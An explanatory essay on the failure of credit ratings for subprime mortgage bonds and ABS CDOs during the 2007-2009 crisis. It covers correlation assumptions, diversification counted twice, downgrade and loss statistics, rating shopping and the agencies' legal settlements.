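Suppose that an agency had avoided all these errors and put the right default probability on every security. Heitfield compared securities that each had about a 0.9% chance of default and would therefore have received the same grade from an agency that rated on default probability. He then calculated how often each would default in a severe shock, meaning one among the worst 2% of outcomes for the systematic factor:

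| Security | Attachment point | Ordinary default probability | Default probability in a severe shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loan | None | 0.90% | 7.9% |
| Senior tranche, 25 loans | 20.0% | 0.85% | 32.3% |
| Senior tranche, 100 loans | 18.5% | 0.90% | 43.0% |
| Senior tranche, unlimited loans | 18.0% | 0.92% | 45.8% |

These severe shocks happen 2% of the time, and the last tranche defaults in 45.8% of them. Its total default risk is therefore 0.92%, since it never defaults in other conditions. For the single loan, only about a sixth of the risk occurs during severe shocks, and the rest comes from individual bad luck that can happen at any time.

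Greater diversification made the tranches perform worse in the shock. A larger pool has steadier losses, so its senior tranche can earn the same grade with less protection beneath it. The arranger uses up that benefit by making the senior tranche bigger, and the thinner protection then fails more often when a shock hits every loan.

In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2008), Coval, Jurek and Stafford prove a general version of this result for a simplified tranche that pays either everything or nothing. If the default probability stays fixed while the pool grows, the tranche's failures become more concentrated in the worst states of the economy. In the limit, the tranche becomes a bet that the economy will not fall below a certain level. Investors should want extra interest for a security that fails when money is scarcest, so this one is worth the least among all securities with the same default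 probability. It is therefore the cheapest security an issuer can supply to buyers who look only at the grade.

It is less certain that buyers overpaid. Coval and colleagues estimated that an investor in a AAA tranche of a corporate credit index could have earned four to five times as much extra interest by taking a comparable risk in stock index options. Wojtowicz (2012), in *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, notes that other economists used the same data with a more flexible model and found the index tranches correctly priced. Professional traders set those prices, and Wojtowicz thinks mispricing was more likely in the CDOs that banks sold directly to pension funds and other buyers who relied on ratings.

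Using the standard models, he calculated that a BBB− tranche should pay almost three times as much extra interest as a BBB− corporate bond, and a BBB− tranche of a second-level CDO about seven times as much, although all three have the same grade. These figures assume that the ratings are exactly right. Even then, he found, highly rated tranches would be prone to large downgrades in a recession, because their expected losses rise steeply when the underlying bonds become more likely to default.

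## What happened to the ratings, and why did they fall together?

Prices fell before the ratings did. The ABX indices, which tracked the cost of insuring subprime RMBS against default, dropped sharply in early 2007 and again from late spring. In June, Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of ABS CDO tranches from two failing Bear Stearns hedge funds. According to MacKenzie, Merrill found that it could sell them for only about 20% of their face value, which set off a repricing of CDOs around the world. By early 2008, the ABX implied almost total losses on BBB subprime bonds.

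### The downgrades

The agencies caught up over the next two years. Benmelech and Dlugosz took all the structured securities that Moody's rated at the start of each year and counted how many it downgraded during that year:

| Period | Tranches downgraded | Average size of a downgrade, in rating steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 885 | 2.5 |
| 2007 | 6,801 | 4.7 |
| January to September 2008 | 29,545 | 5.6 |

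A six-step downgrade takes a AAA bond to A− and a BBB bond to B. Nearly a third of the tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008 had been rated Aaa, and 64% of the downgrades involved securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans. Griffin and Tang describe the same sequence for CDOs, with large losses from mid-2007 and mass downgrades of AAA tranches in 2008 and 2009.

By February 2009, S&P had downgraded $1 trillion of the $2.9 trillion in AAA securities from 2005 to 2007 that depended on US mortgages, or 35%, according to Heitfield. For RMBS alone, Heitfield reports downgrades of $660 billion out of $2.5 trillion, or 27%. That leaves about $340 billion out of $400 billion, or 85%, for ABS CDOs and a few similar vehicles. The 85% is approximate because the published totals are rounded, but AAA tranches of ABS CDOs clearly fared far worse than AAA mortgage bonds.

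### Defaults and losses

The severity of the crisis for AAA mortgage bonds looks very different depending on whether it is measured by downgrades, defaults or losses. A downgrade means an agency has lowered its rating of a security. A default means the security has failed to pay in full, and a loss is money that investors never get back.

MacKenzie compared the default probabilities in S&P's CDO model with what happened to subprime RMBS. The assumed figures are three-year probabilities from June 2006. The actual figures show the share of bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 that had defaulted by July 2009:

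| Original grade | Assumed | Actual | Actual as a multiple of assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The time periods match only loosely, since the bonds ranged in age from less than two years to more than four by July 2009, but this mismatch cannot account for errors of this size. The grades still ranked the bonds correctly, because bonds in each lower grade defaulted more often than those in the grade above.

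Only one in a thousand AAA subprime bonds had defaulted by July 2009, although S&P had already downgraded more than a quarter, by value, of all AAA RMBS from those years. In mid-2008, AAA mortgage bonds issued in 2007 were already trading at about half their face value, partly because few investors were willing to buy such bonds.

The eventual losses were much smaller than those prices suggested. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed RMBS without government backing to the end of 2013 and found that the AAA ones had lost 2.3% on average. AAA bonds backed by subprime loans lost less than that. Later issues did worse than earlier ones, so the average understates losses on bonds from the peak years. A 2.3% loss is far from the collapse that people often associate with these bonds, but it is still poor for a AAA grade, given that Fitch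 put the ten-year chance of any default on a AAA corporate bond at 0.19%.

ABS CDOs did collapse. Their contracts defined an "event of default", which typically occurred when the value of the pool, after adjustments for downgrades, fell below the face value of the AAA tranches. Control of the CDO then passed to the most senior investors, who could take all the incoming cash or sell the pool. An event of default could therefore happen before a AAA tranche had missed a payment, and downgrades of the underlying bonds could help cause it. MacKenzie gives the share of ABS CDOs that had reached this point by 2009:

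| Date of issue | Share with an event of default |
|---|---|
| 2005 | About 30% |
| First half of 2006 | Over 40% |
| Second half of 2006 | Over 70% |
| 2007 | Over 80% |

*Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identifies 727 ABS CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, with an original value of $641 billion, and estimates that investors lost $420 billion, or 65%, of that. The paper calculates the loss on each tranche by subtracting the principal that investors had received by March 2011, and the value of whatever remained, from the original balance. About 71% of the losses had already occurred, and the rest were estimated.

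Senior AAA tranches, at the top of the structure, lost 55% of their principal on average. Junior AAA tranches, which had the same grade but took losses before them, lost 80% on average, and more than half of them lost everything. Tranches at every grade below AAA lost over 90% on average. CDOs issued from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20% and 29%, while those issued in 2004 lost 44% and those issued in 2007 lost 84%.

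The $420 billion probably counts some losses twice. CDOs often held tranches of other CDOs, so a single defaulted mortgage bond could cause a loss in one CDO and again in a second that held tranches of the first. This may partly explain why the figure is so much higher than the $290 billion that the International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2008. The percentages for individual grades don't have this problem.

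Even for CDOs, default did not necessarily mean total loss. In *ABS CDO Losses and Valuation*, Goodman and colleagues modelled 420 deals and the 20,797 mortgage bonds inside them in early 2008. They predicted that 86% of the senior AAA tranches and 99% of the BBB tranches in subprime mezzanine deals from 2006 and 2007 would default, but that the senior AAA tranches would lose only 43% of their value on average. Cordell and colleagues, with three more years of data, put the loss at over 70%.

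Banks and insurers had to record falls in market value long before the final losses were known. By January 2009, financial institutions worldwide had written down $218 billion on ABS CDOs and $85 billion on RMBS, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz, even though the RMBS market was several times larger. Citigroup alone wrote down $34.1 billion on ABS CDOs, and AIG $33.2 billion.

### Why thin tranches fail together

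The AAA tranches of mortgage bonds and of mezzanine ABS CDOs depended on the same kinds of home loans. They fared differently because the CDOs were built from BBB tranches, which were thin slices near the bottom of each mortgage deal.

Suppose a CDO holds BBB tranches from 100 subprime pools, and each tranche absorbs its own pool's losses from 4% to 5%. If every pool loses 3%, each pool's junior tranches absorb the loss and the CDO loses nothing. If every pool loses 10%, all 100 BBB tranches are wiped out, and so are all of the CDO's own tranches, including the AAA ones.

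Real pools would not all lose exactly the same amount. But each one contained thousands of loans from across the country, so individual misfortunes and local slumps largely averaged out, leaving the pools much alike. Suppose that pool losses vary around their national average with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, following a normal distribution. The CDO then fares as follows:

| Average loss across the pools | BBB tranches that lose money | Loss on the CDO's whole pool |
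|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 98% | 80% |
| 6% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | All | 100% |

When mortgage losses rise from 3% to 5%, the CDO goes from losing almost nothing to losing four-fifths of its pool. On average, the AAA tranches of mezzanine CDOs began to take losses only after the CDO's pool had lost about 25%, so they would lose nothing if the mortgage pools lost 4% but nearly three-quarters of their value if the mortgage pools lost 5%.

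The same example shows how weakly linked loans can produce tightly linked tranches. Suppose that pools normally lose 2%, but there is a 1-in-50 chance of a slump in which they lose 6%. If a lender loses half the balance of each defaulted loan, 4% of borrowers default in normal times and 12% in the slump. The average default probability *p* is then 4.16%, and the chance that two loans from different pools both default is

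0.98 × 0.04² + 0.02 × 0.12² = 0.186%

The default correlation between those loans, by the two-bond formula, is (0.00186 − 0.0416²) / (0.0416 × 0.9584), or about 0.003, so anyone who studied individual loans would find them almost independent. But nearly every BBB tranche defaults in the slump and almost none defaults otherwise, so the default correlation between two tranches is above 0.99.

Each BBB tranche in this example has about a 2% chance of default, which is lower than Fitch's ten-year figure for BBB corporate bonds, so its rating is fair. The CDO's AAA tranches are built from these BBB tranches and fail in the same slump, so they are no safer. They also have about a 2% chance of default, ten times Fitch's figure for AAA.

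Actual BBB tranches covered a somewhat wider band of losses. Cordell and colleagues found that the average subprime deal had 8% of its pool beneath the A-rated tranches, so pool losses of 8% would wipe out all the BBB tranches. In early 2007, forecasters expected losses of 3% to 5%. Losses had to reach only about 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast to make a mezzanine CDO worthless. On average, the AAA tranches of the mortgage deals would start to lose money only when pool losses exceeded 23%, or five to eight times the forecast.

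By 2008, market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on subprime deals from the boom, far above 8% and just below 23%. This range fits the record well, since most AAA mortgage tranches survived while mezzanine ABS CDOs failed almost completely. The AAA tranches of the mortgage deals and the CDOs had similar nominal protection, at 23% and 25% of their respective pools. But the mortgage deals held home loans, whose losses stop well short of 100% because the lender can sell the houses, while the CDOs held BBB tranches, which could all go to zero.

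High-grade ABS CDOs mostly held RMBS tranches rated A or better, so it took a deeper slump to damage them. But their AAA tranches were larger and had less subordinated debt beneath them to absorb losses. By July 2009, between 21% and 37% of subprime bonds in the A range had defaulted.

Cordell and colleagues go further and argue that these CDOs could have failed without any fall in house prices. They cite a 2005 Lehman Brothers report in which analysts warned that new BBB subprime bonds were at risk of downgrades if growth in house prices slowed to 5% a year. The report is good evidence that the bonds had a narrow margin of safety. But a downgraded bond may still pay in full, so the warning doesn't show that the CDOs could have failed without a fall in prices.

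### Diversification counted twice

MacKenzie argues that the agencies gave mortgage CDOs credit for diversification twice. The RMBS analysts first gave each mortgage pool credit for being spread across the country. The CDO analysts, who worked in a separate group, took the resulting ratings as given and gave credit again by assuming a modest correlation of around 0.3 between the bonds.

The second step makes sense for a CDO of corporate bonds. A company can fail because of fraud or a bad product, and those causes rarely strike 100 companies at once, so pooling 100 corporate bonds removes much of the risk. A tranche of a mortgage pool has little such risk left. Most of its remaining risk comes from a possible national slump, and buying 100 tranches instead of one barely reduces that risk.

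Before the crisis, people in the market often defended ABS CDOs by pointing out that since the Great Depression, American house prices had fallen substantially only in particular regions, not nationwide. Had that pattern continued, it would have been a good reason to trust a mortgage bond backed by loans from many regions. But a CDO added little geographical spread to that of the bonds inside it, so the pattern gave little reason to trust CDOs more than those bonds, though many people did.

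Cordell and colleagues point to a similar mistake in how the agencies gave credit for holding bonds from different issuers. This credit would have been reasonable if one bank had securitized loans from the Northeast and another loans from California, but the agencies' own rules encouraged every issuer to mix regions. The bonds were also similar in age, since lenders usually sold their loans into securities soon after making them. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that about three-quarters of the ABS CDOs in their sample consisted of mortgages from 2005 and 2006.

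MacKenzie considers what would have happened if the RMBS analysts had rated the CDOs with their own method. A AAA mortgage tranche had to survive a Depression scenario in which a risky subprime pool might lose about 20% of its balance. Less than half that loss was enough to wipe out the BBB tranches of an average deal, so a CDO made of those tranches would have received almost no cash and its AAA tranches would have defaulted. Under this method, a mezzanine ABS CDO could hardly have supported any large AAA tranche.

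This argument requires only the RMBS group's scenario and the attachment points of the bonds. A full analysis would have been much harder, because the analysts would have had to combine the loan records behind a hundred or more securities, predict defaults across the whole set, and follow the cash through each mortgage deal's payment rules and then through the CDO's. Many ABS CDOs also held tranches of other ABS CDOs, which made such calculations very slow. Because a CDO's manager could usually replace bonds in the pool, the agency would have had to start again after each change. MacKenzie's interviewees told him that the full calculation was still not really practical several years later.

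The agencies did do something like this for corporate CDO-squareds, which are CDOs backed by tranches of other corporate CDOs. In a method called a "drilldown", analysts ignored the tranches' ratings, merged all the underlying corporate debts into one pool and ran the copula model on that pool. This gave credit for diversification only once and showed when several of the CDOs held debts of the same company. It also made CDO-squareds less profitable to create, and their market stayed far smaller than the market for ABS CDOs.

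MacKenzie thinks the agencies used a stricter method for CDO-squareds than for ABS CDOs because of how they divided their work. The CDO group rated both corporate CDOs and the CDO-squareds built from them, so it already had the models and data for both levels. Rating ABS CDOs involved two groups, and an interviewee at one agency said they communicated very poorly. MacKenzie's evidence counts against the idea that the pursuit of fees explains everything, since the agencies also earned fees on CDO-squareds and still used the stricter method. But that method was easier to apply to CDO-squareds, because a pool of a few hundred companies is far simpler to model than hundreds of thousands of home loans.

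### The check that found a correlation of 0.8

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one of the agencies tried a simplified drilldown on mortgage CDOs, out of what one of them described to MacKenzie as "intellectual curiosity". They used Vasicek's model, the oldest and simplest of the Gaussian copulas.

They first chose the correlation between mortgages that made the model match the typical ratings of RMBS tranches, which was between 0.3 and 0.4. They then simulated losses on the mortgages, distributed those losses at random among the deals, and recorded each time a BBB tranche defaulted. The correlation between defaults of different BBB tranches was around 0.8, while the agencies' CDO models assumed around 0.3.

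The specialists fitted the model to the existing RMBS ratings, so they did not need to predict a housing crash or fault their colleagues' work. Even if every BBB rating was right, the correlation between BBB tranches had to be much higher than the figure in use. At an asset correlation of 0.8, almost none of a CDO could be rated AAA.

They never wrote up the result. ABS CDOs were not their responsibility at the time, and they knew that their method was crude. The story comes from an interview, and MacKenzie cites no document confirming the number. The model also treated all mortgages as alike. It assumed a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between them, far above the 0.15 in the international bank capital rules, and this may have pushed the result up. Still, Hull and White later used lower mortgage correlations and also found that BBB tranches from different pools would default together, so the general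 finding does not depend on that assumption.

Goldman Sachs began to model ABS CDOs in a broadly similar way at about the same time. It fitted its model to the interest margins on mortgage bonds rather than to the bonds' ratings, and its results also seem to have been much more pessimistic than the standard method's. In late 2006 the bank decided to sell or hedge its mortgage positions. MacKenzie could not establish whether the model influenced that decision.

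### The same inputs in hundreds of deals

CDO ratings fell together because the CDO models used RMBS ratings as inputs. When an agency downgraded a large batch of RMBS, the default probabilities in its CDO model rose for hundreds of deals at once, and those deals no longer met the requirements for their ratings.

Few people independently checked the grades of the bonds inside CDOs. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009), a Harvard undergraduate thesis based on data from 735 ABS CDOs, reports that CDO analysts relied almost completely on automated models and had little incentive to check those grades. Heitfield cites an international committee of central banks, which found that even sophisticated investors, who probably made their own assessments of CDO tranches, appeared to have relied on the agencies' grades for the RMBS inside.

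A second or third rating added less than it seemed to. An agency that had not rated a mortgage bond would often take another agency's grade and lower it slightly, which at least one analyst at Moody's considered improper. Cordell and colleagues compared 1,840 AAA tranches of ABS CDOs and found no significant difference in losses between those rated by only Moody's and S&P and those rated by all three agencies. They take this as a sign that the agencies' models were much the same. Agreement among three agencies is weak evidence that a grade is right if they share a method and most of their inputs.

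The deals were also built alike. Barnett-Hart found that the share of AAA debt at issuance was strikingly uniform across CDOs, even though they held very different assets and were arranged by different banks. The average protection beneath the AAA tranches fell from 25% in 2002 to less than 15% in 2007, while the pools were getting riskier. Benmelech and Dlugosz also noted the uniformity, and argue that it compounded any mistake in a rating model, because arrangers used the same model to design one CDO after another. If each deal had been designed differently, the same mistake would have left some AAA tranches with more protection than they needed.

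Many CDOs even depended on the same individual bonds. From 2002 until the subprime market shut down, between 88% and 92% of each year's BBB subprime bonds went into CDOs. Cordell and colleagues traced each bond by its identification number and found that the 5,496 BBB subprime bonds issued from 1998 to 2007 appeared in the 727 CDOs 36,901 times, an average of almost seven times each. In some cases, several CDOs each owned a small piece of the same bond. In others, a CDO held a synthetic position, meaning it insured someone else against the bond's default without owning the bond.

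Synthetic positions, in which a CDO insured a bond instead of buying it, allowed the total exposure to a bond to exceed the bond's size. Arrangers turned $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds into $140 billion of CDO assets. One deal, Abacus 2007-AC1, consisted of 90 of these insurance contracts, worth $2 billion, on bonds with an original value of $1.238 billion. If one of those bonds defaulted, its owners lost money and so did every CDO that had insured it. The CDOs' insurance payments were transfers to investors who had bet against the mortgage market, but the losses still fell on many AAA tranches at the same time.

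CDOs also bought one another's tranches. Between 58% and 74% of CDO debt rated BBB to AA, by value, went into other CDOs, and 628 of the 727 deals held at least some. The rating of a CDO that bought such a tranche depended on the RMBS ratings and on the correlation assumptions made for both CDOs. An error in the RMBS ratings or in the first CDO's assumptions therefore carried through to the second CDO's rating.

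As Cordell and colleagues stress, all these connections were public and in principle anyone could have traced them at any time, but the researchers themselves needed specialist commercial software and access to its underlying data files. Ten of the deals disclosed no details of what they held, and trustees often reported inconsistently on the others, sometimes listing the same synthetic position twice. An investor assessing a single CDO could have discovered that it held BBB subprime bonds, but would have found it much harder to see how many other CDOs depended on the same ones.

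## Was the correlation assumption to blame, or something else?

The best-known explanation for the failed ratings is the Gaussian copula. In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) called David X. Li's formula "instrumental" in causing the losses. Others blame the fall in house prices, lax standards at the rating agencies, or how arrangers chose their raters and bonds.

### The formula

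In Salmon's account, Li's method reduced the links among thousands of loans to a single correlation number, and banks used it to turn almost anything into AAA bonds. The number came from the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against default. These contracts had existed for less than ten years, during which house prices soared, so the correlations came out low. Senior managers could understand the single number but not the mathematics behind it, and they ignored warnings that correlations are unstable.

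This account fits mortgage CDOs poorly. The rating agencies mostly used an older model than Li's, and they took their correlations for mortgage bonds from expert judgment and past rating changes, not from swap prices. Salmon's best evidence is about the inputs, and it could have applied under any formula. Kai Gilkes, who had spent ten years at rating agencies, told him that if the agencies had built in a cushion for falling house prices, "they would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO".

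In *A device for being able to book P&L*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) reply directly to Salmon. They draw on 114 interviews, including 29 with quants, the specialists who build banks' financial models. Of the eight quants they interviewed before the crisis, five gave an opinion of the copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth defended it but conceded that it tends to underestimate extreme events.

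Quants mainly complained that the model did not match market prices. If the copula were right, a single correlation would reproduce the prices of every tranche of the same pool, but matching the prices of the safest tranches always required a higher correlation than matching those of the mezzanine ones. In May 2005, after S&P cut General Motors and Ford to junk status, this mismatch grew so large that on some days the standard model could not match the prices at any correlation.

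Banks kept using the copula because their accounts and bonuses depended on it. A credit deal might earn its profit over five to ten years, but traders wanted all of it counted toward the current year's bonus. Accountants would agree only if the valuation relied on observable inputs and a standard model, and the standard model was the copula. Risk controllers used it too, so a trader with a better model would have seemed to be taking unhedged risks. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that a model's most important role in a bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

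Five opinions are a small sample, and they came from people at banks and hedge funds rather than rating agencies. The interviews also show where the largest losses arose. The trading desks that relied on the copula dealt mainly in corporate debt. They might lose a billion dollars, but destroying a global bank took losses of something like $20 billion to $50 billion. Losses of that size came from ABS CDOs, which other departments often built with little modelling of their own. MacKenzie got a blank stare when he asked a senior figure at a firm that managed ABS CDOs which correlation model it had used; the firm had relied on the rating agencies.

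MacKenzie and Spears blame the formula less than the way the rating agencies used it. CDO analysts rated mortgage bonds almost as if they were corporate bonds, using default probabilities from good years and assuming only modest correlations. Changing the formula would not have fixed these serious faults.

### House prices

Witt, the former Moody's manager, blames the housing market, saying that Moody's and virtually the whole capital market failed to grasp the size of the housing bubble until 2007. Moody's models for both RMBS and CDOs relied on fairly recent data, so they implicitly assumed that house prices would not fall far across the whole country. Earlier versions had made the same assumption. In his view, the loans got worse and the models did not capture the decline, but the models themselves had not become more lenient.

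Witt was defending his own record, but his claim about the CDO models is credible for mezzanine deals, where the copula was stricter than the method it replaced. An unforeseen fall in house prices is a less convincing explanation for the rest, since S&P expected few downgrades even when it tested falls close to those that occurred.

### Standards for mortgage bonds

Moody's also said it had responded to riskier lending. Michael Kanef, who ran its structured finance group, told the Senate in 2007 that Moody's had raised its loss expectations for subprime pools, and the protection it required on them, by about 30% between 2003 and 2006.

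In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) tested whether protection had kept up with risk. They matched 3,144 subprime and Alt-A mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007 with 12.1 million underlying loans. Alt-A loans ranked between prime and subprime, and many of the borrowers gave little proof of income. To avoid hindsight, the researchers estimated a simple default model for each six-month group of deals, using only data available before those deals came to market. The model included only facts about loans, house prices and unemployment that the agencies could have used.

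The protection beneath the AAA tranches of subprime deals rose between 2001 and the end of 2004, then stayed roughly flat until mid-2007. But the loans became much riskier in 2006 and 2007, even according to the simple model. Adjusted for loan risk, the required protection therefore rose until 2004 and fell significantly from early 2005 to mid-2007. Kanef's claim and the charge that standards fell can both be true, because an agency can require more protection than it did in 2003 and still require too little for the loans it is rating.

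Ashcraft and colleagues also found that the ratings contained useful information. Riskier pools generally had smaller AAA tranches, and pools with less protection beneath their highly rated tranches usually had fewer defaults. The agencies were weakest at rating deals with many loans made on little or no proof of the borrower's income. These deals did worse than their ratings implied, even compared with other risky deals. The pattern held for deals from every year between 2001 and 2007, and investors could have seen it in public data before the crisis began. A fall in house prices therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

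The economists Rajan, Seru and Vig suggest why a default model might fail in this way. A lender that keeps its loans has reason to check whatever affects repayment, including things that are hard to record, such as how secure the borrower's job is. A lender that sells its loans has less reason to do so, because it is paid for what appears in the file, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Once most lenders sell their loans, new borrowers are riskier than earlier borrowers with identical files. A model fitted to the older loans will then predict too few defaults, even if its users forecast house prices correctly. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) lists this change among the reasons the bonds inside CDOs could have looked safer than they were.

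Standards declined as new deals peaked, which fits the idea that agencies lowered them to earn fees. Ashcraft and colleagues say their results are consistent with that idea but do not settle it. Overworked analysts with outdated models could have produced the same pattern.

### Did the agency follow its own CDO model?

Griffin and Tang mainly asked whether CDO ratings matched the output of a rating agency's own model. They obtained model inputs and results for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They did not name the agency, but they identified it as S&P in later work with Jordan Nickerson.

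For each deal, the model produced a "scenario default rate", a level of defaults so high that the chance of exceeding it was no greater than the chance of default allowed for a AAA bond. If the rate was 30%, Griffin and Tang took the model to allow 70% of the deal to be AAA. They then compared that with the share the agency actually rated AAA:

| What the CDO held | Share allowed by the model | Share rated AAA | Gap in percentage points |
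|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 62.4% | 72.8% | 10.4 |
| Loans | 56.6% | 72.6% | 16.0 |
| ABS, mostly mortgage bonds | 71.7% | 79.8% | 8.1 |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 56.8% | 71.5% | 14.7 |
| All 916 CDOs | 63.4% | 75.5% | 12.1 |

The agencies had always said that a committee, not a model, decided each rating. They cited the manager's experience, outside insurance and access to emergency cash as reasons to depart from the model. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the gap between the model's results and the actual ratings. Deals with larger gaps were also downgraded more later, even after controlling for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the committees had added useful information, those deals should have done better.

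Judgment may not explain the whole gap, though. The paper treats defaults and losses as interchangeable, but a pool with a 36.6% default rate, the average implied by the table, loses less than 36.6% of its value if investors recover part of each defaulted bond. With a 40% recovery, which Griffin and Tang assume in their own simulations, the loss is 22%. A AAA tranche covering 75.5% of the deal would take no loss, because the 24.5% beneath it would absorb the full 22%. If the agency's scenario rate counted defaults before recoveries, as its name suggests, recoveries alone could explain the average gap.

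Recoveries could also explain much of another pattern in the data. The gap was largest, at 26.8 points, for the fifth of deals where the model allowed the least AAA debt. Recoveries make the most difference where the assumed default rate is highest, and in that group a 40% recovery would account for 23 of the 26.8 points. Griffin and Tang checked 408 deals to see whether the separate analysis of cash flows, which includes recoveries, explained the gap, and found that it did not. Even so, the 12.1-point gap could greatly overstate how far the agency departed from its model.

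Griffin and Tang have firmer evidence that the agency did not apply its published standard for AAA. Of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met the agency's stated limit on the chance of default, while more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. From about April 2007, most new deals met the AAA limit exactly, yet the agency kept using the looser limit to monitor older deals. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The looser limit added only about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, so it can't have caused the collapse.

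They estimate that without either kind of leniency the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB. That estimate depends mostly on the disputed 12.1-point gap. The gap also cannot explain why ABS CDOs did so badly, because it was smallest for them. By July 2009 the agencies had downgraded 78.6% of the AAA tranches of ABS CDOs in the sample, but only 30% of the AAA tranches of CDOs backed by loans, where the gap was largest.

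S&P had denied any such bias in general terms. Its president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that there was "no evidence of any misconduct by our analysts", and pointed out that an SEC review had not found S&P lowering its standards to please issuers. In the same review, the SEC found an email in which an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half the risk in one deal, and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

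A shorter study by Griffin and Tang, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, avoids the problem of recoveries by comparing two groups within one agency that used the same model. The ratings group dealt with the banks and graded new deals, while the surveillance group monitored them afterwards. In 355 CDOs, within six months of the original rating, the surveillance group assumed correlation that was on average 14.9% higher than the ratings group had assumed, and judged the assets slightly riskier. The increase in correlation was most common in ABS CDOs. It also appeared in deals that had already bought all their assets, so changes to the pool do not explain it.

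Under the surveillance group's assumptions, about a fifth of the deals had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for the grade, and the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the surveillance report. Deals with larger increases in assumed correlation later suffered more downgrades. The agencies concede that their correlations were too low but say they came from historical data, not from a wish to please clients. That defence doesn't explain why the analysts who dealt with clients used lower figures than their colleagues. Still, these differences are much smaller than the gap between the 0.3 that S&P assumed for subprime bonds and the 0.8 that specialists at one agency found in their informal check.

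### Shopping for ratings

An arranger who disliked one agency's view could take the deal to another. Witt recalls that Moody's market share dropped from 75% to 25% when it tightened its standards for commercial mortgage securities at the start of the crisis. Eric Kolchinsky, who later held Witt's job rating ABS CDOs, told the FCIC that he had managed to refuse only one deal, and that the banker then got two AAA ratings with another agency's help.

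If arrangers dropped the strictest agency, securities with one rating should do worse than those with several. Benmelech and Dlugosz found some support for this in data up to January 2008. After allowing for the type and age of the security, AAA tranches with one rating were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with two. In another version of the test, the difference was about half as large and not statistically significant. In any case, only about 6% of all tranches, and less than 1% of CDO tranches, had a single rating.

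Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite for CDOs, using a longer record of 2,790 deals. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had accepted lower interest on the tranches with two ratings. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the agencies were "catering", or relaxing their own standards to match a more lenient rival. A second rating offers no protection if both agencies relax their standards.

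In a sample of 716 CDOs, Moody's and S&P's default correlations for the same deal differed by 57.2% on average, and their default probabilities by 30.3%. In a common model, those differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. Yet the two agencies almost always gave AAA to the same tranches. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7% more than its own model did. Moody's exceeded its own model by about half as much when S&P's assumptions were more lenient.

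It is also uncertain how much of any gap in these figures came from judgment. The later downgrades are stronger evidence. When S&P had initially judged a deal's assets to be riskier than Moody's did, it later downgraded the deal more severely than Moody's, and the reverse was also true. The agencies had disagreed from the start about how risky the assets were, but the AAA ratings did not show this.

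### Choosing the bonds

Arrangers also chose which bonds to put into a CDO. The agencies' CDO models treated all bonds with the same rating as equally risky, so an arranger could buy the ones that paid the most interest, which investors usually considered the riskiest. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used software to find the highest-paying pool that would still support a large AAA tranche. A third worked for a firm that sold such software to banks.

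*Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) matched the contents of 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 with a database of more than 84,000 ABS. Bonds inside CDOs suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as those of bonds with the same initial rating that stayed outside. Among bonds that also had similar interest rates and other visible features, downgrades were still 50% to 100% worse for those inside CDOs. A buyer who studied those features could therefore have detected only part of the problem.

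This could mean that arrangers knew something about the bonds that buyers did not. But arrangers had little room to select among BBB subprime bonds, because CDOs took about 90% of them from 2002 onward. Many of the equally rated bonds left out of CDOs must have been other kinds of debt. The study is good evidence that CDOs gathered the weakest assets at each grade, but weaker evidence that anyone picked out the worst subprime bonds. Either way, the true default probabilities were higher than those in the agencies' CDO models, apart from any error in correlation.

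### The settlements

The US Department of Justice and some states took legal action over the ratings. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to the department, 21 states and the District of Columbia.

Neither company admitted breaking the law, but each agreed to a statement of facts. S&P acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models. Moody's acknowledged that it had departed from its published standards in some ratings without telling the wider market. These admissions support the view that commercial pressure influenced the models, although no court tested the evidence or decided which ratings would have been different without that pressure.

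### Where the blame falls

Correlation deserves only a small part of the blame for the performance of AAA mortgage bonds. The RMBS analysts did not use a correlation figure, and their Depression scenario gave most AAA tranches enough protection. Ospina and Uhlig's *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* describes the misrating of these bonds as modest and finds that most losses fell on a small share of securities. The errors came mainly from underestimating what a fall in house prices would do to increasingly weak loans, and the decline in standards after 2004 made them worse. The same errors did far more damage to the BBB tranches, which had much less protection.

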